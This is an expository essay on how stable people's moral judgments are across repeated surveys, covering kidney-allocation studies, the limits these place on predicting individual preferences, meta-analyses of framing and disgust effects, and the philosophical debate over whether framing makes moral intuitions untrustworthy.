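Participants chose A 52.9% of the time. The pair was one of three in that study that the researchers designed to be controversial. In the three uncontroversial pairs, most of the differences between the two patients favored the same patient, and more than 99% of answers agreed.

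The researchers measured each person's response stability, which is the share of their answers to a repeated question that match their usual answer. Someone who chooses Patient A in eight sessions out of ten has a response stability of 80%. Response stability can't be lower than 50%, because the usual answer is whichever one the person gives at least half the time. Response instability is the remainder, 20% in this example.

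In the larger study, response stability averaged between 99.0% and 99.6% for the uncontroversial pairs and between 85.8% and 87.9% for the controversial ones. In the smaller study, it averaged between 90% and 95% for the three pairs meant to be controversial, though only one of them divided people as much as the researchers had intended.

Individuals varied widely around the averages. For each controversial pair in the larger study, at least 15 participants gave the same answer every time, while eight or nine departed from their usual answer more than 30% of the time. Only five of the 52 participants were fully consistent on all six pairs.

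In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version, again with Sinnott-Armstrong. They described each patient by eight features, including past violent crimes and the chance that the patient's body would reject the kidney. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. In the easiest pairs, seven features favored one patient and one favored the other; in the hardest, four features favored each. Average response instability ranged from 6% to 20%, and was lowest for the easiest pairs.

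Those figures come from the 404 people who completed at least three of the five sessions, out of 1,410 who took part and 1,227 who passed every attention check. People who return to the kidney survey several times are probably more conscientious than those who drop out, so the figures may understate how unstable ordinary survey participants' answers are. Neither study included doctors or patients, who have more experience of the question or more at stake.

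### How often two answers by the same person differ

When response stability is 86%, a person asked the same question twice would give different answers more than 14% of the time, because either answer could differ from their usual one.

Let s be the probability that a person gives their usual answer, and suppose that the answers on two occasions are independent. The two answers differ if the first is usual and the second isn't, or the reverse, which has probability 2s(1 − s). If everyone had s = 0.86, the two answers would differ nearly one time in four (2 × 0.86 × 0.14 ≈ 0.24).

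But people are not all equally stable. Some never change, and others come close to tossing a coin. Boerstler and colleagues report standard deviations of about 14 percentage points, and this spread lowers the average chance of a difference. With average stability m and standard deviation d, the average of 2s(1 − s) is:

2m(1 − m) − 2d² = 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 − 2 × 0.14² = 0.241 − 0.039 ≈ 0.20

When the same person answers a controversial pair twice, the two answers differ roughly one time in five. The true rate may be one or two percentage points higher, because the researchers estimated each person's usual answer from at most 20 responses, which makes people look slightly more stable than they are.

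Rehren's 14% and the kidney studies' 14% therefore measure different things. Rehren counted reversals between two occasions, which corresponds to the kidney studies' figure of one in five. On that measure, answers to the controversial kidney choices were less stable than answers to the average sacrificial dilemma, although the comparison is rough because Rehren's participants could also answer "neither".

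Suppose a developer asks each person about such a pair once, and scores a machine learning system on how often it predicts that answer. The system has a description of the patients and a record of the person's other choices, but no information about what makes the person answer differently on different days. It therefore makes the same prediction each time it gets the same pair. Even with better algorithms or more training data, the best it can do is predict the person's usual answer, which will match about 86% of the answers people actually give.

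A system that perfectly reproduced one earlier answer from each person would do worse, matching the next answer only about 80% of the time, because some of those earlier answers would be ones the person doesn't usually give. A system that gave the same answer for everybody would do even worse. The table shows all three limits for the controversial pairs in the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues.

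| Controversial pair | Predicting each person's usual answer | Repeating one earlier answer from each person | Giving everyone the more popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 80% | 63% |
| 2 (shown above) | 86% | 81% | 53% |
| 3 | 88% | 83% | 72% |

The limit depends on the question. For the uncontroversial pairs it is about 99%, so a test of easy cases can hide the problem almost completely. On an ordinary test containing both kinds of question, nobody can tell how close a system is to the limit without asking people some of the same questions again. The models that Boerstler and colleagues fitted to individual participants averaged 89% accuracy in the larger study. The models may have missed something about how people decide, or they may have captured nearly everything they could. The data can't show which, because only six of the pairs were repeated.

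Pooling many people's answers removes much of the individual inconsistency, but may still leave doubt about which answer should win. Boerstler and colleagues point out that with this much instability, it is hard to be certain that Patient A, with 52.9% of the choices, is the favorite. That is true, but with only 52 participants, it would be uncertain even if every participant had answered consistently.

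### Whether people change how they decide

A person who changes their answer to one question may still be choosing between patients in the same way as before. To look for changes in how people decide, both research teams fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. They then used each person's models to predict choices for a large set of patient pairs and counted how often the predictions from different sessions agreed. This agreement is called model stability.

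In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, models fitted to two sessions by the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average. Some disagreement is inevitable because each session provides only about 60 answers for fitting a model. To estimate how much, the researchers invented a participant who always gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer, broke ties by who had more elderly dependents, and so on. Models fitted to this perfectly consistent participant's sessions agreed only 88.6% of the time. More than half of the apparent change in real people's decision-making could therefore come from the fitting. The remaining gap of nine points suggests that people do vary in how they decide, provided that the models can learn how a real person decides about as easily as they learn the invented rule.

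The researchers were surprised that models of different people agreed 73.4% of the time, almost as often as models of the same person built from different sessions. A fairer comparison would probably show a larger gap, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the models of a single person used one session each and were therefore much noisier.

Keswani and colleagues used a stricter measure that allows for agreement by chance:

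model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, their model stability is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. Model stability tended to be lower when two sessions were further apart. The correlation was weak (−0.12) but informative, because purely random variation would not increase with time.

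They then split participants at the median on both measures, which produced four groups: 147 people who were stable on both, 153 who were unstable on both, and about 50 in each of the mixed groups. A median split puts about half of the people below the line however stable everyone is, so the 153 may have been unstable only relative to the other participants.

The researchers also trained AI models to predict the participants' choices. With one type of neural network, trained separately on each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points with GPT-2, an early language model that they trained on everyone's answers together, but GPT-2 made more errors than the individual models for all four groups.

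As expected, inconsistent people are harder to predict. For those who were unstable on both measures, predictions also got worse over time. When models were trained on one session and tested on later ones, their error rate rose with the number of questions since training. The increase was statistically significant for models trained on the first, third and fourth sessions, and just short of significant for the second. If these people's answers had been equally random throughout, the error rate would have stayed the same, so either their way of deciding drifted or their answers became more random as they got tired of the task.

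### Why people change their answers

Some of the movement must be measurement error. Someone whose opinion hasn't changed might choose 5 on a seven-point scale one week and 6 the next. In Rehren's study, almost half of the ratings changed between the first two sessions, and many of those changes may be of this kind. Reversals that average more than half the length of the scale are harder to explain this way. People's moral judgments in real life may also be steadier than their survey answers. That would reassure moral philosophers, but it wouldn't help a developer who has only the survey answers.

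Inattention, at least in its crudest form, is fairly easy to rule out as another explanation for changed answers. People who click at random or confuse the two patients should make mistakes on easy pairs too, yet participants in the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues were about 99% stable on those. They also had to confirm every choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

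Skimming is harder to rule out. A person who reads only the top line or two will usually choose the same patient each time in an easy pair, because most lines favor that patient. In a controversial pair, the answer could depend on which feature is at the top, and the researchers changed the order of the features between presentations. Some of the apparently spontaneous instability could therefore be a framing effect caused by the changed order.

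The response times are some evidence against this. For all three controversial pairs, people took longer to give their unusual answers than their usual ones. For the pair shown above, the averages were 13.7 and 9.1 seconds. Leaving out the fastest responses did not make people look more stable. Still, the median time for an unusual answer was only 8 seconds, which isn't long to compare two patients on five features. Keswani and colleagues also found that slower people were somewhat less stable overall, but that people with unstable responses and unstable models answered faster than people with unstable responses and stable models. Haste may explain some people's instability even if it doesn't explain most of it.

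Difficulty has better support. What seems to make a pair difficult is how close the decision is, rather than the amount of information. One of the uncontroversial pairs differed on all five features, just like the controversial ones, and people were still 99% stable on it. To measure closeness, both teams used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each feature a weight and adds up a score for each patient:

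ln(probability of choosing A ÷ probability of choosing B) = A's score − B's score

Under the model, a person chooses each patient half the time when the scores are equal. The person chooses the higher-scoring patient about 86% of the time when the difference is 1.8, and more than 99% of the time when it is 5. Someone whose weights never change can therefore give nearly the same answers every time on easy pairs but often change their answers on close ones. Boerstler and colleagues found the expected pattern for the controversial pairs, where a person's stability had a correlation of 0.43 with the gap between the scores that person seemed to give the two patients.

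Keswani and colleagues found the same relationship in a much larger sample, but part of it may come from how they measured difficulty. The Bradley–Terry model gives small weights to a person who answers erratically, so every pair looks like a close call for that person. Boerstler and colleagues avoided this by rescaling each person's weights to the same overall size, but the later paper's definition of difficulty doesn't include this step. The same doubt applies to the finding that people with more complex decision models were less stable. The researchers measured complexity by how evenly a model spread importance over the features, and random answers would also tend to produce an even spread.

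A person who is indifferent between two options can change their answer without making a mistake. The kidney studies gave people no way to say that neither patient had the stronger claim. A participant who believed this had to pick someone, and could pick A one day and B the next without any change of opinion. People who believe in genuine moral dilemmas would say the same of someone whose conflicting moral requirements can't be compared. Boerstler and colleagues note that the patients themselves would not be indifferent. But indifference can't explain every change, because 14% of Rehren's participants switched from one side to the other even though they could choose "neither".

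Simpler strategies explain less of the instability. Keswani and colleagues found that some people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, giving more importance to whatever they cared about most, but their answers to the repeated pairs were relatively stable. They may have been working out what they thought, or getting tired and looking for a shortcut. The researchers suggest that an AI system should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but admit that the two can't be distinguished from a record of choices alone. The people who were unstable on both measures kept using many features and changing how much each one mattered. The total change in their weights rose steadily over the sessions, but this proves little because a running total can't fall.

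The remaining explanation is that people really changed their minds, which would be unobjectionable if they had thought about a case for a week and come to a better view. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used the third session of the dilemma study to test this. If people had changed their minds for a reason, most of the changes should have lasted. But many people who reversed once then reversed again, which put them back on their original side of the midpoint. In Rehren's analysis, the odds of reversing between the second and third sessions were more than seven times as high for people who had already reversed on that case between the first and second as for people who had not.

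Two other checks also gave little sign that reflection caused most of the reversals. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about willingness to revise one's beliefs were no more likely to reverse. Although 46.5% of participants said they had thought about the cases or discussed them between sessions, only 16% said that this had changed their mind about any of them, and those people accounted for fewer than one in five of the reversals. This is not conclusive, because people are not always aware of why they change their minds, but it would be surprising if reflection caused most of the changes and showed up so little in both checks.

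People revise their judgments in a sensible direction when something prompts them to. The 1,313 participants in *Fallible but improvable* judged five pairs of equivalent cases, then judged them all again. The second time, one group saw the cases separately as before, another saw the two cases in each pair side by side, and a third also saw their own earlier answers and had to say whether these were consistent.

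| Second round | Inconsistent pairs that became fully consistent | Average fall in total inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Cases shown separately | 38% | 23% |
| Cases shown side by side | 52% | 38% |
| Side by side, with earlier answers and a question about consistency | 51% | 48% |

The percentages in the middle column overstate how much participants improved, because pairs that were inconsistent in the first round would tend to look more consistent in the second even if people had answered partly at random. This doesn't explain the advantage of seeing the cases side by side, since all three groups started from nearly the same level. The further fall in the last row was not statistically significant. Participants may have realized that the researchers wanted consistent answers, and a person can become consistent by giving up the better of two judgments. Even so, the result suggests that many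 people care about treating like cases alike and will act on that once they notice a conflict.

Someone who answers the same dilemma twice, alone and a week apart, has no such prompt. The most likely explanation for most of the instability is therefore that people lean only weakly one way on close questions, and small, mostly irrelevant things decide their answer on a given day. Real changes of mind probably account for a minority of it. These proportions are guesswork, because none of these studies manipulated the possible causes. An experiment could give some participants good arguments between sessions and others nothing, then use a third session to see which participants' changes had lasted.

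## How large framing effects are when the studies are pooled

In some of the experiments on wording and order, groups differed by 50 percentage points, and in others they didn't differ, so a writer could easily support almost any view of framing effects by choosing which experiments to mention. A meta-analysis reduces this problem by collecting every study that meets stated criteria and averaging the results, with more weight on the more precise ones.

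McDonald and colleagues pooled studies of valence framing. They searched three databases, looked through 3,613 articles and kept 109, which reported 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Two of the researchers had to agree on each article. To qualify, an experiment had to give the options the same expected value in both versions (for example, the same number of lives saved on average). It also had to involve a moral topic from a list that included killing, stealing, price gouging and cannibalism. The researchers excluded experiments in which people decided about their own medical treatment, played games for money, or stated a choice or preference "instead of making a moral judgment".

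The results they included don't seem to fit that last rule. The disease problem asks for a preference, yet in one of their comparisons, 116 of the 243 results came from its original version and another 91 from versions with a different catastrophe or number of lives, together 85% of the total. The average therefore mostly measures how people choose between a sure thing and a gamble with other people's lives. That choice is arguably a moral one however the question is worded, but the average contains little about lying, stealing or breaking promises.

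### The average effect

To combine results measured on different scales, the researchers converted each one to Cohen's d. This is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers are spread. By convention, psychologists call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When different people saw the two versions, the average d was 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 0.57. When the same people saw both, it was 0.67, but the two figures are not comparable because d in those studies was calculated using the standard deviation of people's changes in answer instead of the standard deviation of their answers.

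Percentages are easier to interpret. Suppose that each person leans toward or away from an option to some degree and says yes if the leaning is strong enough, and that these leanings follow a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution. Then:

ln(odds of yes in one version ÷ odds of yes in the other) = d × π/√3 ≈ 1.81 × d

A d of 0.50 means that about 61% say yes to one version and 39% to the other, if the two are equally far from an even split. The same d corresponds to a smaller gap when most people agree. If 90% say yes to the more favorable version, about 78% say yes to the other. The original disease problem, with its 72% and 22%, has a d of about 1.2, more than twice the pooled average.

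The results also vary a lot around the average, and the researchers estimate that about 80% of this variation is beyond what chance would produce. The true effect seems to have a standard deviation of about 0.3 across experiments, so a new experiment could plausibly have a true effect anywhere from slightly below zero to about 1.1.

The researchers looked for features of the experiments that might explain this, using only the studies in which different people saw the two versions.

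| Comparison | First group's d | Second group's d | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lives at stake, or not | 0.51 | 0.43 | No |
| Students, or other people | 0.52 | 0.46 | No |
| In person, or online | 0.50 | 0.50 | No |
| Original disease problem, or modified versions of it | 0.54 | 0.53 | No |
| Original disease problem, or all other scenarios | 0.55 | 0.46 | Yes (p = 0.02) |

The disease problem is more unusual than the last row suggests, because 91 of the 127 "other" results came from modified versions of it. If every result counts equally, the remaining 36 must average about 0.3 for the whole group to average 0.46. This figure is rough because the actual analysis weighted results unequally, but it suggests that framing has a noticeably smaller effect on other moral questions. The researchers also couldn't test whether the effect depends on one option being a gamble,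 because nearly all the scenarios included a gamble.

### Results that never reached a journal

Journals are more likely to publish an experiment that finds an effect. A small experiment needs a large observed effect to reach statistical significance, so if nonsignificant results stay unpublished, the small experiments in print will show larger effects than the big ones. McDonald and colleagues found this pattern very clearly. They also found a large cluster of results around p = 0.05, the usual threshold for significance, and thought it very unlikely to be a coincidence. They suspected that journals were rejecting results that missed the threshold, or that researchers were adjusting their analyses, perhaps without realizing it, until their results reached it.

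To correct for this, they used trim-and-fill, which adds hypothetical small studies with weak or opposite results until the small studies are spread evenly around the average. It added 93 studies, and the average d fell from 0.50 to 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28). On the same assumptions as before, a d of 0.22 corresponds to about 55% against 45%.

The lower figure fits the suspicious cluster. The average result came from about 178 people. If the true effect is 0.22, an experiment of that size, with 89 people in each group, has about a 31% chance of reaching significance, so roughly two out of three such experiments should not have reached it.

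Still, the estimate of 0.22 is more uncertain than its confidence interval indicates. It depends on 93 studies that may not exist, and on the assumption that small studies show larger effects only because small studies that found weak effects are missing. Some researchers may have used small samples because they had good reason to expect a large effect.

A better check is to run the experiment again in many places and report every result. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, did this for 13 psychological effects, including the disease problem, by giving the same short set of online tasks to 6,344 people in 36 samples, 11 of them outside the United States. Ten of the effects replicated consistently. The disease problem was one of them, though its effect was distinctly smaller than in the original experiment. Another effect that replicated was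 a difference in wording first reported in 1941, when 62% of Americans said the country should not "allow" speeches against democracy but only 46% said it should "forbid" them. Like McDonald and colleagues, the team found that taking part online rather than in a laboratory made little difference.

The disease problem's framing effect has also appeared in other tests. The psychologist David Mandel suggested that ambiguous wording caused the effect, but Joe and Leif (2013), in *Exactly*, a post on the blog Data Colada, reported that it persisted when they made the wording precise. In 2021, Otterbring and colleagues replicated Tversky and Kahneman's result with both real and hypothetical diseases. So publication bias may well have inflated the pooled average, but it did not create the disease problem's effect. There is much less evidence of this quality about other moral questions. No pooled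 estimate of moral framing effects seems to have appeared since 2021, and nobody seems to have run a comparable test of the trolley cases in many laboratories.

### Whether 80% of judgments would stay the same

Demaree-Cotton drew a much more reassuring conclusion from an earlier survey of the research. For each result, she calculated the difference between the percentages of people who gave a particular answer under two frames. The difference averaged 20 percentage points across 30 statistically significant results. She concluded that about 80% of judgments would have been the same under the other frame.

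In some ways her method worked against her own argument. She left 12 results out of the average because they were not statistically significant, and including them at face value lowers the average gap to about 16 points. However, 24 of the 42 results came from a single 2012 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, and she gave each result the same weight regardless of sample size.

All the results in her table concern the order of the cases or whether the agent is "you" or someone else, although McDonald and colleagues described her survey as mainly about valence framing. They also said that their own analysis showed moral intuitions to be less reliable than she had suggested, but the effects in the two analyses are about the same size before correction for publication bias. Their d of 0.50 is a gap of about 22 percentage points near an even split, compared with her 20, and the correction reduces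 it to about 10.

Their statistical objection is much better. A 20-point gap between two groups does not mean that a randomly chosen person has a 20% chance of changing their answer. McDonald, Yin and colleagues had made a similar objection in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (2019) to the philosopher Joshua May's argument that framing affects only a minority of moral judgments, and only in small ways. They disputed his estimates and added that framing would be a problem even if those estimates were right.

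Neither side worked out what the percentages imply about the flip share. The gap between two groups is only the minimum flip share, as the limits given earlier show. The flip share equals the gap plus 2c, where c is the share of people who would flip in the less common direction.

In Haidt and Baron's experiment, 88% of one group and 66% of the other rated a lie to a friend as worse than a lie to a stranger. The 22-point gap is the share of people who would give this rating only under the first group's framing, minus the share who would give it only under the second's. The second share can't exceed 12%, because 88% of the first group gave the rating, so between 22% and 46% of people would change their answer with the framing. Demaree-Cotton used 22%, which is correct only if the second share is zero.

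The upper limit is unrealistic because it requires as many people as possible to move in the unusual direction. We can reasonably assume that people who say yes to one version are at least as likely to say yes to the second as people who say no to it. If so, the flip share is at most what it would be if the two answers were unrelated, which is 38% in this example. The table applies the same reasoning to both analyses.

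| Yes rates | Nobody moves in the unusual direction | Answers to the two versions unrelated | Highest possible flip share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% and 66% (Haidt and Baron) | 22% | 38% | 46% |
| Average over Demaree-Cotton's 30 results | 20% | 46% | 69% |
| 61% and 39% (d = 0.50) | 22% | 52% | 100% |
| 55% and 45% (d = 0.22) | 10% | 50% | 100% |

So at most 80% of judgments would stay the same, and the true figure is probably lower. Rehren found that people wavered when he repeated the same dilemmas, which makes it very unlikely that c is zero, though flips of that kind are not effects of the frame. Counting how many people switched in each direction in the 19 articles where people saw both versions could narrow the range considerably.

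Demaree-Cotton acknowledged that her 20% could mean that everybody's judgment depends on the frame one time in five, or that a fifth of people are always affected and the rest never are. Group percentages can't show which is true.

The flip share also gives a minimum rate of error. Suppose that exactly one answer is correct, and that it is the same in both versions. Someone who flips is right in one version and wrong in the other. Someone who doesn't flip is either right in both or wrong in both. Averaged over the two versions:

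average error = ½ × flip share + share of people who are wrong in both versions

The average error is therefore at least half the flip share. For Haidt and Baron's question, that is at least 11%.

This helps Demaree-Cotton in one respect, because a flip share of 20% guarantees only that the error rate is at least 10%. But she also treated judgments that would stay the same 80% of the time as 80% reliable, although a stable judgment can be wrong. On average over the two orders, 77% of Haidt and Baron's participants said that lying to the friend was worse. If they were right, the average error rate was 23%, and if they were wrong, it was 77%, whatever the flip share. We can detect that kind of error without a framing experiment, because when two people give opposite answers to a question with one correct answer, one must be wrong. This calculation doesn't apply if the case is a genuine moral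 dilemma with no single correct answer.

### Bad smells and dirty desks

McDonald and colleagues also count the influence of a bad smell on moral judgment as a framing effect because the smell, like the way a case is presented, is irrelevant to whether an act is wrong. Psychologists have tested such effects by making people feel disgusted before or while they judge someone's behavior. They have sprayed foul smells, seated people at a dirty desk, given them a bitter drink, and shown them the scene from the film *Trainspotting* in which an addict digs through a filthy toilet for his drugs. Several well-known studies found that disgust made people's judgments harsher.

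Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, pooled 50 such experiments. Unlike McDonald and colleagues, they asked researchers for unpublished results.

| Experiments | Average d |
|---|---|
| All 50 | 0.11 |
| The 31 published ones | 0.17 |
| The 19 unpublished ones | 0.03 |
| Published ones, after trim-and-fill | −0.01 |

When responses are split almost evenly, even an effect of d = 0.11 would be a difference of only about 5 percentage points between groups. An experiment would need roughly 1,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, but the experiments in this research averaged about 100 people in total.

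Landy and Goodwin think that even 0.11 is probably too high. People working at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter, and people watching the *Trainspotting* scene may disapprove of the addict. Either feeling could make their later judgments harsher even if disgust had no effect. Landy and Goodwin also found that unpleasant tastes and smells had a larger effect than disgusting pictures, while imagined or remembered disgust had essentially none. Few experiments used tastes or smells, though, so their larger effect may not hold up in further studies.

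A pooled analysis of 13 experiments also found tentative signs that disgust makes people condemn acts that are not wrong (d = 0.21). But *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions* reported later experiments, with 87 and 510 people, in which disgust did not make neutral acts seem wrong or wrong acts seem worse. The statistical analysis favored the conclusion that disgust has no effect.

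People who are easily disgusted tend to judge others more harshly. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, pooled data from 72,443 people and found an average correlation of 0.23. But this compares different people, who may also differ in other ways. Landy and Goodwin mention that political conservatives tend to be both more easily disgusted and, at least in some circumstances, more punitive, which could produce a correlation even if a bad smell never changed anyone's moral judgment.

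## Whether framing effects make moral intuitions untrustworthy

The pooled results show roughly how large framing effects are, but not how much they should worry someone who relies on moral intuitions. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks they should worry us a great deal. In his 2008 chapter *Framing Moral Intuitions*, he argued in five steps:

1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make those intuitions unreliable, and they ought to know this, they need inferential confirmation to be justified in holding them.
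2. Wherever framing effects influence moral intuitions, the intuitions are unreliable.
3. In many circumstances, moral intuitions are subject to framing effects.
4. We ought to know that they are.
5. So in those circumstances, our moral intuitions are not justified without inferential confirmation.

Inferential confirmation is support from other beliefs. Someone who ought to know that her watch often stops needs a reason besides the watch to believe it is noon, and step 1 applies the same standard to moral beliefs.

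The argument challenges the claim that moral intuitions can be justified without inference. It does not imply that our intuitions are false or that nobody has justified moral beliefs. McDonald and colleagues, Sinnott-Armstrong among them, say that moral judgments can still be justified through inference. Intuitionists explain non-inferential justification in several ways. Robert Audi thinks intuitions can have it when they follow the right kind of reflection, Russ Shafer-Landau thinks they can when a reliable process produces them, and William Tolhurst thinks they can when they seem true to us and we have no reason to doubt them.

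Step 5 covers only cases where framing has an effect. But Sinnott-Armstrong drew a broader conclusion, quoted in the lecture notes *Framing Effects*, that "no moral intuitions are justified noninferentially". Some critics dispute that framing makes intuitions unreliable, and others dispute generalizing from some intuitions to all of them.

### Whether a changed verdict involves an error

Suppose a woman reads the "kill" version of Switch and judges that it is wrong to turn the trolley, but would have judged that it isn't wrong if she had read the "save" version. These verdicts don't strictly contradict each other, because they are about two differently worded stories. Demaree-Cotton explains that they are still inconsistent, because anyone who judges an act wrong is committed to the same verdict on every case that is the same in all morally relevant respects. The woman would therefore be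 mistaken about one of the two versions, even if nobody can tell which.

One reply is that the versions are not equivalent, because frames carry information. A doctor who tells a patient how many people survive an operation, rather than how many die, may be hinting that she recommends it, and the patient may be right to take the hint. McDonald and colleagues answer that critics would have to show this case by case, and that framing effects still reveal unreliability whenever the frames are equivalent. The reply also creates a problem for intuitionists. If a reader approves of an act because the questioner seems to approve of it, the reader is relying on an inference about the questioner rather than a moral intuition.

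Another reply is that order effects reflect reasonable updating. Someone who has just rejected the push in Footbridge has a new consideration to apply to Switch. This could explain why order affects Switch so much more than Footbridge. If she is confident about Footbridge but unsure about Switch, and thinks the cases are similar, it makes sense for her to judge Switch the same way.

If people update reasonably, those who have read both cases should reach similar verdicts whichever case came first, but the experiments rarely asked for final verdicts. The closest evidence comes from philosophers' judgments about general principles after reading all the cases, and it is mixed. Even if the updating reply is right, it seems to help Sinnott-Armstrong more than his opponents. If comparing Switch with Footbridge improves a person's verdict on Switch, her first verdict needed checking, and another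 belief now supports the improved one.

Step 2 also assumes that wording and order are morally irrelevant, and no experiment can establish that. Bedke makes a similar objection to Joshua Greene and Peter Singer, who dismiss some intuitions as responses to irrelevant factors. He points out that they need intuition to tell them which factors are irrelevant. Sinnott-Armstrong has a good answer, because he and his colleagues rely on factors that both sides already agree are irrelevant. He can use the intuitionists' own beliefs against them without explaining how those beliefs are justified.

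### How much error is too much

We sometimes misperceive things, but few philosophers conclude that we are never justified in believing what we see. Demaree-Cotton therefore thinks that being subject to framing effects isn't enough to make intuitions unreliable. In her version of step 2, intuitions are unreliable if they are *sufficiently likely to be determined by* framing. A frame determines a person's belief if she would have formed an incompatible one had the frame alone been different. Step 3 must then be that many moral intuitions are this likely to be determined by framing, and she thinks the evidence doesn't show that.

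If two frames produced opposite verdicts in everyone, the verdicts could be right only half the time. She suspects that people overestimate the problem by drawing the same conclusion when the frames change only some people's verdicts.

Sinnott-Armstrong declined to name an exact limit on how probable error can be before a belief is unjustified. But in *How to Apply Generalities* (2008), a reply to two critics, he said that a belief is not justified if it is reasonable for the believer to put its probability of error as high as 0.45. Demaree-Cotton compared this figure with her estimate that 80% of judgments would stay the same, and concluded that he had not shown intuitions to be unreliable. However, her estimate measures the stability of judgments rather than their probability of error, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

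To illustrate an unreliable judgment, Demaree-Cotton imagines that 90% of people call an act right under one frame and 20% do so under another. If the act is right, 10% of people are mistaken under the first frame and 80% under the second, an average error rate of 45% across the two frames. If it isn't right, 90% and 20% are mistaken, an average of 55%. Both averages reach Sinnott-Armstrong's figure.

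The table applies the same calculation to the trolley results of Lanteri and colleagues.

| Act | Accepted it, Switch first | Accepted it, Footbridge first | Average error if the act is acceptable | Average error if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the trolley in Switch | 94% | 78% | 14% | 86% |
| Pushing the man in Footbridge | 46% | 48% | 53% | 47% |

The order in which the dilemmas were presented hardly affected judgments of Footbridge, but those judgments were split so evenly that more than 45% of them are wrong whichever answer is correct. Order clearly affected judgments of Switch, yet only 14% of them are wrong if turning the trolley is acceptable. Disagreement between people can therefore reveal far more error than framing effects do.

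Sinnott-Armstrong also appeals to disagreement, self-interest, emotion and the influence of the rich and powerful. He compares relying on an intuition that other people don't share to reading one thermometer picked at random from a box of a hundred, some of which are unreliable. Bedke thinks this overstates the problem, because we can sometimes be justified in believing our own eyes even when other people report seeing something different. A person might also have grounds for thinking that her intuitions are more reliable than most. Framing effects make that harder to maintain, because they suggest that she could easily have had the opposite intuition if the case had been presented differently.

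People can also differ greatly from the average. In the study by Lanteri and colleagues, 22% of those who read Footbridge first rejected turning the trolley, compared with 6% of those who read Switch first. If reading Footbridge first led nobody to accept turning the trolley who would otherwise have rejected it, then 73% of those who rejected it after Footbridge would have accepted it in the other order. Of those who accepted it when Switch came first, only 17% would have changed their answer. Demaree-Cotton mentions this complication but uses the average, because people outside a laboratory rarely know which frame is affecting them. But someone who has just condemned one killing and is about to condemn a milder one can know, and so has reason to be more careful than the average suggests.

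Outside the laboratory, several frames may also affect a judgment at once. If three independent frames each had a 20% chance of determining a judgment, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Frames could also cancel each other out. Demaree-Cotton knew of no research on how they combine, and McDonald and colleagues still described this as unclear in 2021.

### What is at stake

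McDonald and colleagues say that the acceptable level of unreliability depends partly on the stakes. An error rate that is harmless in a conversation about imaginary trolleys might be unacceptable when a mistaken moral judgment could break up a family or a friendship. They concede that science alone can't set that limit.

A simple calculation shows why stakes might matter. Let p be the probability that an intuition is wrong, q the probability that the person would still be wrong after checking it, L the harm that a mistake would do, and c the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile when:

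(p − q) × L > c

Whether an error rate is too high depends on the purpose. If checking would reduce the probability of error from 20% to 10%, it is worthwhile whenever the harm from a mistake would be more than ten times the burden of checking.

But this is a reason to check an intuition before acting on it, not a reason to think it was unjustified. An intuitionist can say that a doctor's belief about what she ought to do is justified and that she should still ask a colleague. To reach step 5, Sinnott-Armstrong needs the further claim that higher stakes raise the standard for justification itself. Demaree-Cotton finds that claim interesting but says Sinnott-Armstrong would have to argue for it.

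She also suggests that we might tolerate more unreliability if framing only made people stricter about permissible acts, because it would then never lead them to approve of something wrong. That isn't very reassuring in the trolley case, where someone who wrongly refuses to turn the trolley lets five people die instead of one. Framing also seems to work in both directions, since the "save" wording made people more willing to turn the trolley than the "kill" wording did.

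### From trolley cases to every moral belief

Tolhurst and Shafer-Landau replied to Sinnott-Armstrong's chapter in the same 2008 volume, and Miller (2009) summarizes their replies in *Moral Psychology, Volume 2*, a review of the book. Tolhurst doubted that step 5 followed from the other steps. His main complaint was that Sinnott-Armstrong had given no good reason to think that framing accounts for a significant share of the intuitions people form in ordinary life.

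Shafer-Landau thought step 5, as worded, added nothing new, because we already knew that many moral intuitions are unjustified. To threaten intuitionism, Sinnott-Armstrong would need to show that because framing affects moral beliefs in many circumstances, *every* moral belief needs inferential confirmation. Shafer-Landau rejected that conclusion, insisting that no change in wording or context would shake his belief that it is wrong to deliberately torture, humiliate and rape a child.

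Sinnott-Armstrong can accept that this belief is unshakable. His answer concerns what people have reason to think about a belief when all they know is that it is a moral belief. He illustrated this in 2011 with an example about wine, which Hermann describes. Suppose that 60% of the wine sold in California was made there. If you buy a glass in California and know nothing else about it, it is reasonable to put the probability that the wine is Californian at 0.6. You should lower your estimate if you learn that the glass came from a shop where 99% of the wine is Italian, and raise it if you learn that it came from a winery that sells only its own wine. Until you learn something like this, 0.6 remains reasonable, even if the glass did come from the winery. A feeling that the wine tastes Californian shouldn't change your estimate unless you are an expert taster.

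A moral intuition is supposed to be justified without being inferred from anything else. Sinnott-Armstrong argues that an informed adult has good reason to believe that a large percentage of moral beliefs are false, so she should assign a large probability of error to each of her own unless she has special evidence that it belongs to a more reliable group. Her belief is unjustified if she lacks such evidence, and if she has it, she can infer the belief from it, so the justification is inferential after all. His 2011 version of the argument has twelve steps and draws on evidence about emotion, partiality and disagreement as well as framing.

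The conclusion requires only that the believer be disposed to accept the supporting claims, not that they go through any inference. The argument also applies only to informed adults. Sinnott-Armstrong's examples of uninformed believers are children and medieval peasants, and his argument allows a medieval peasant to have non-inferential justification for a belief when a modern psychologist does not.

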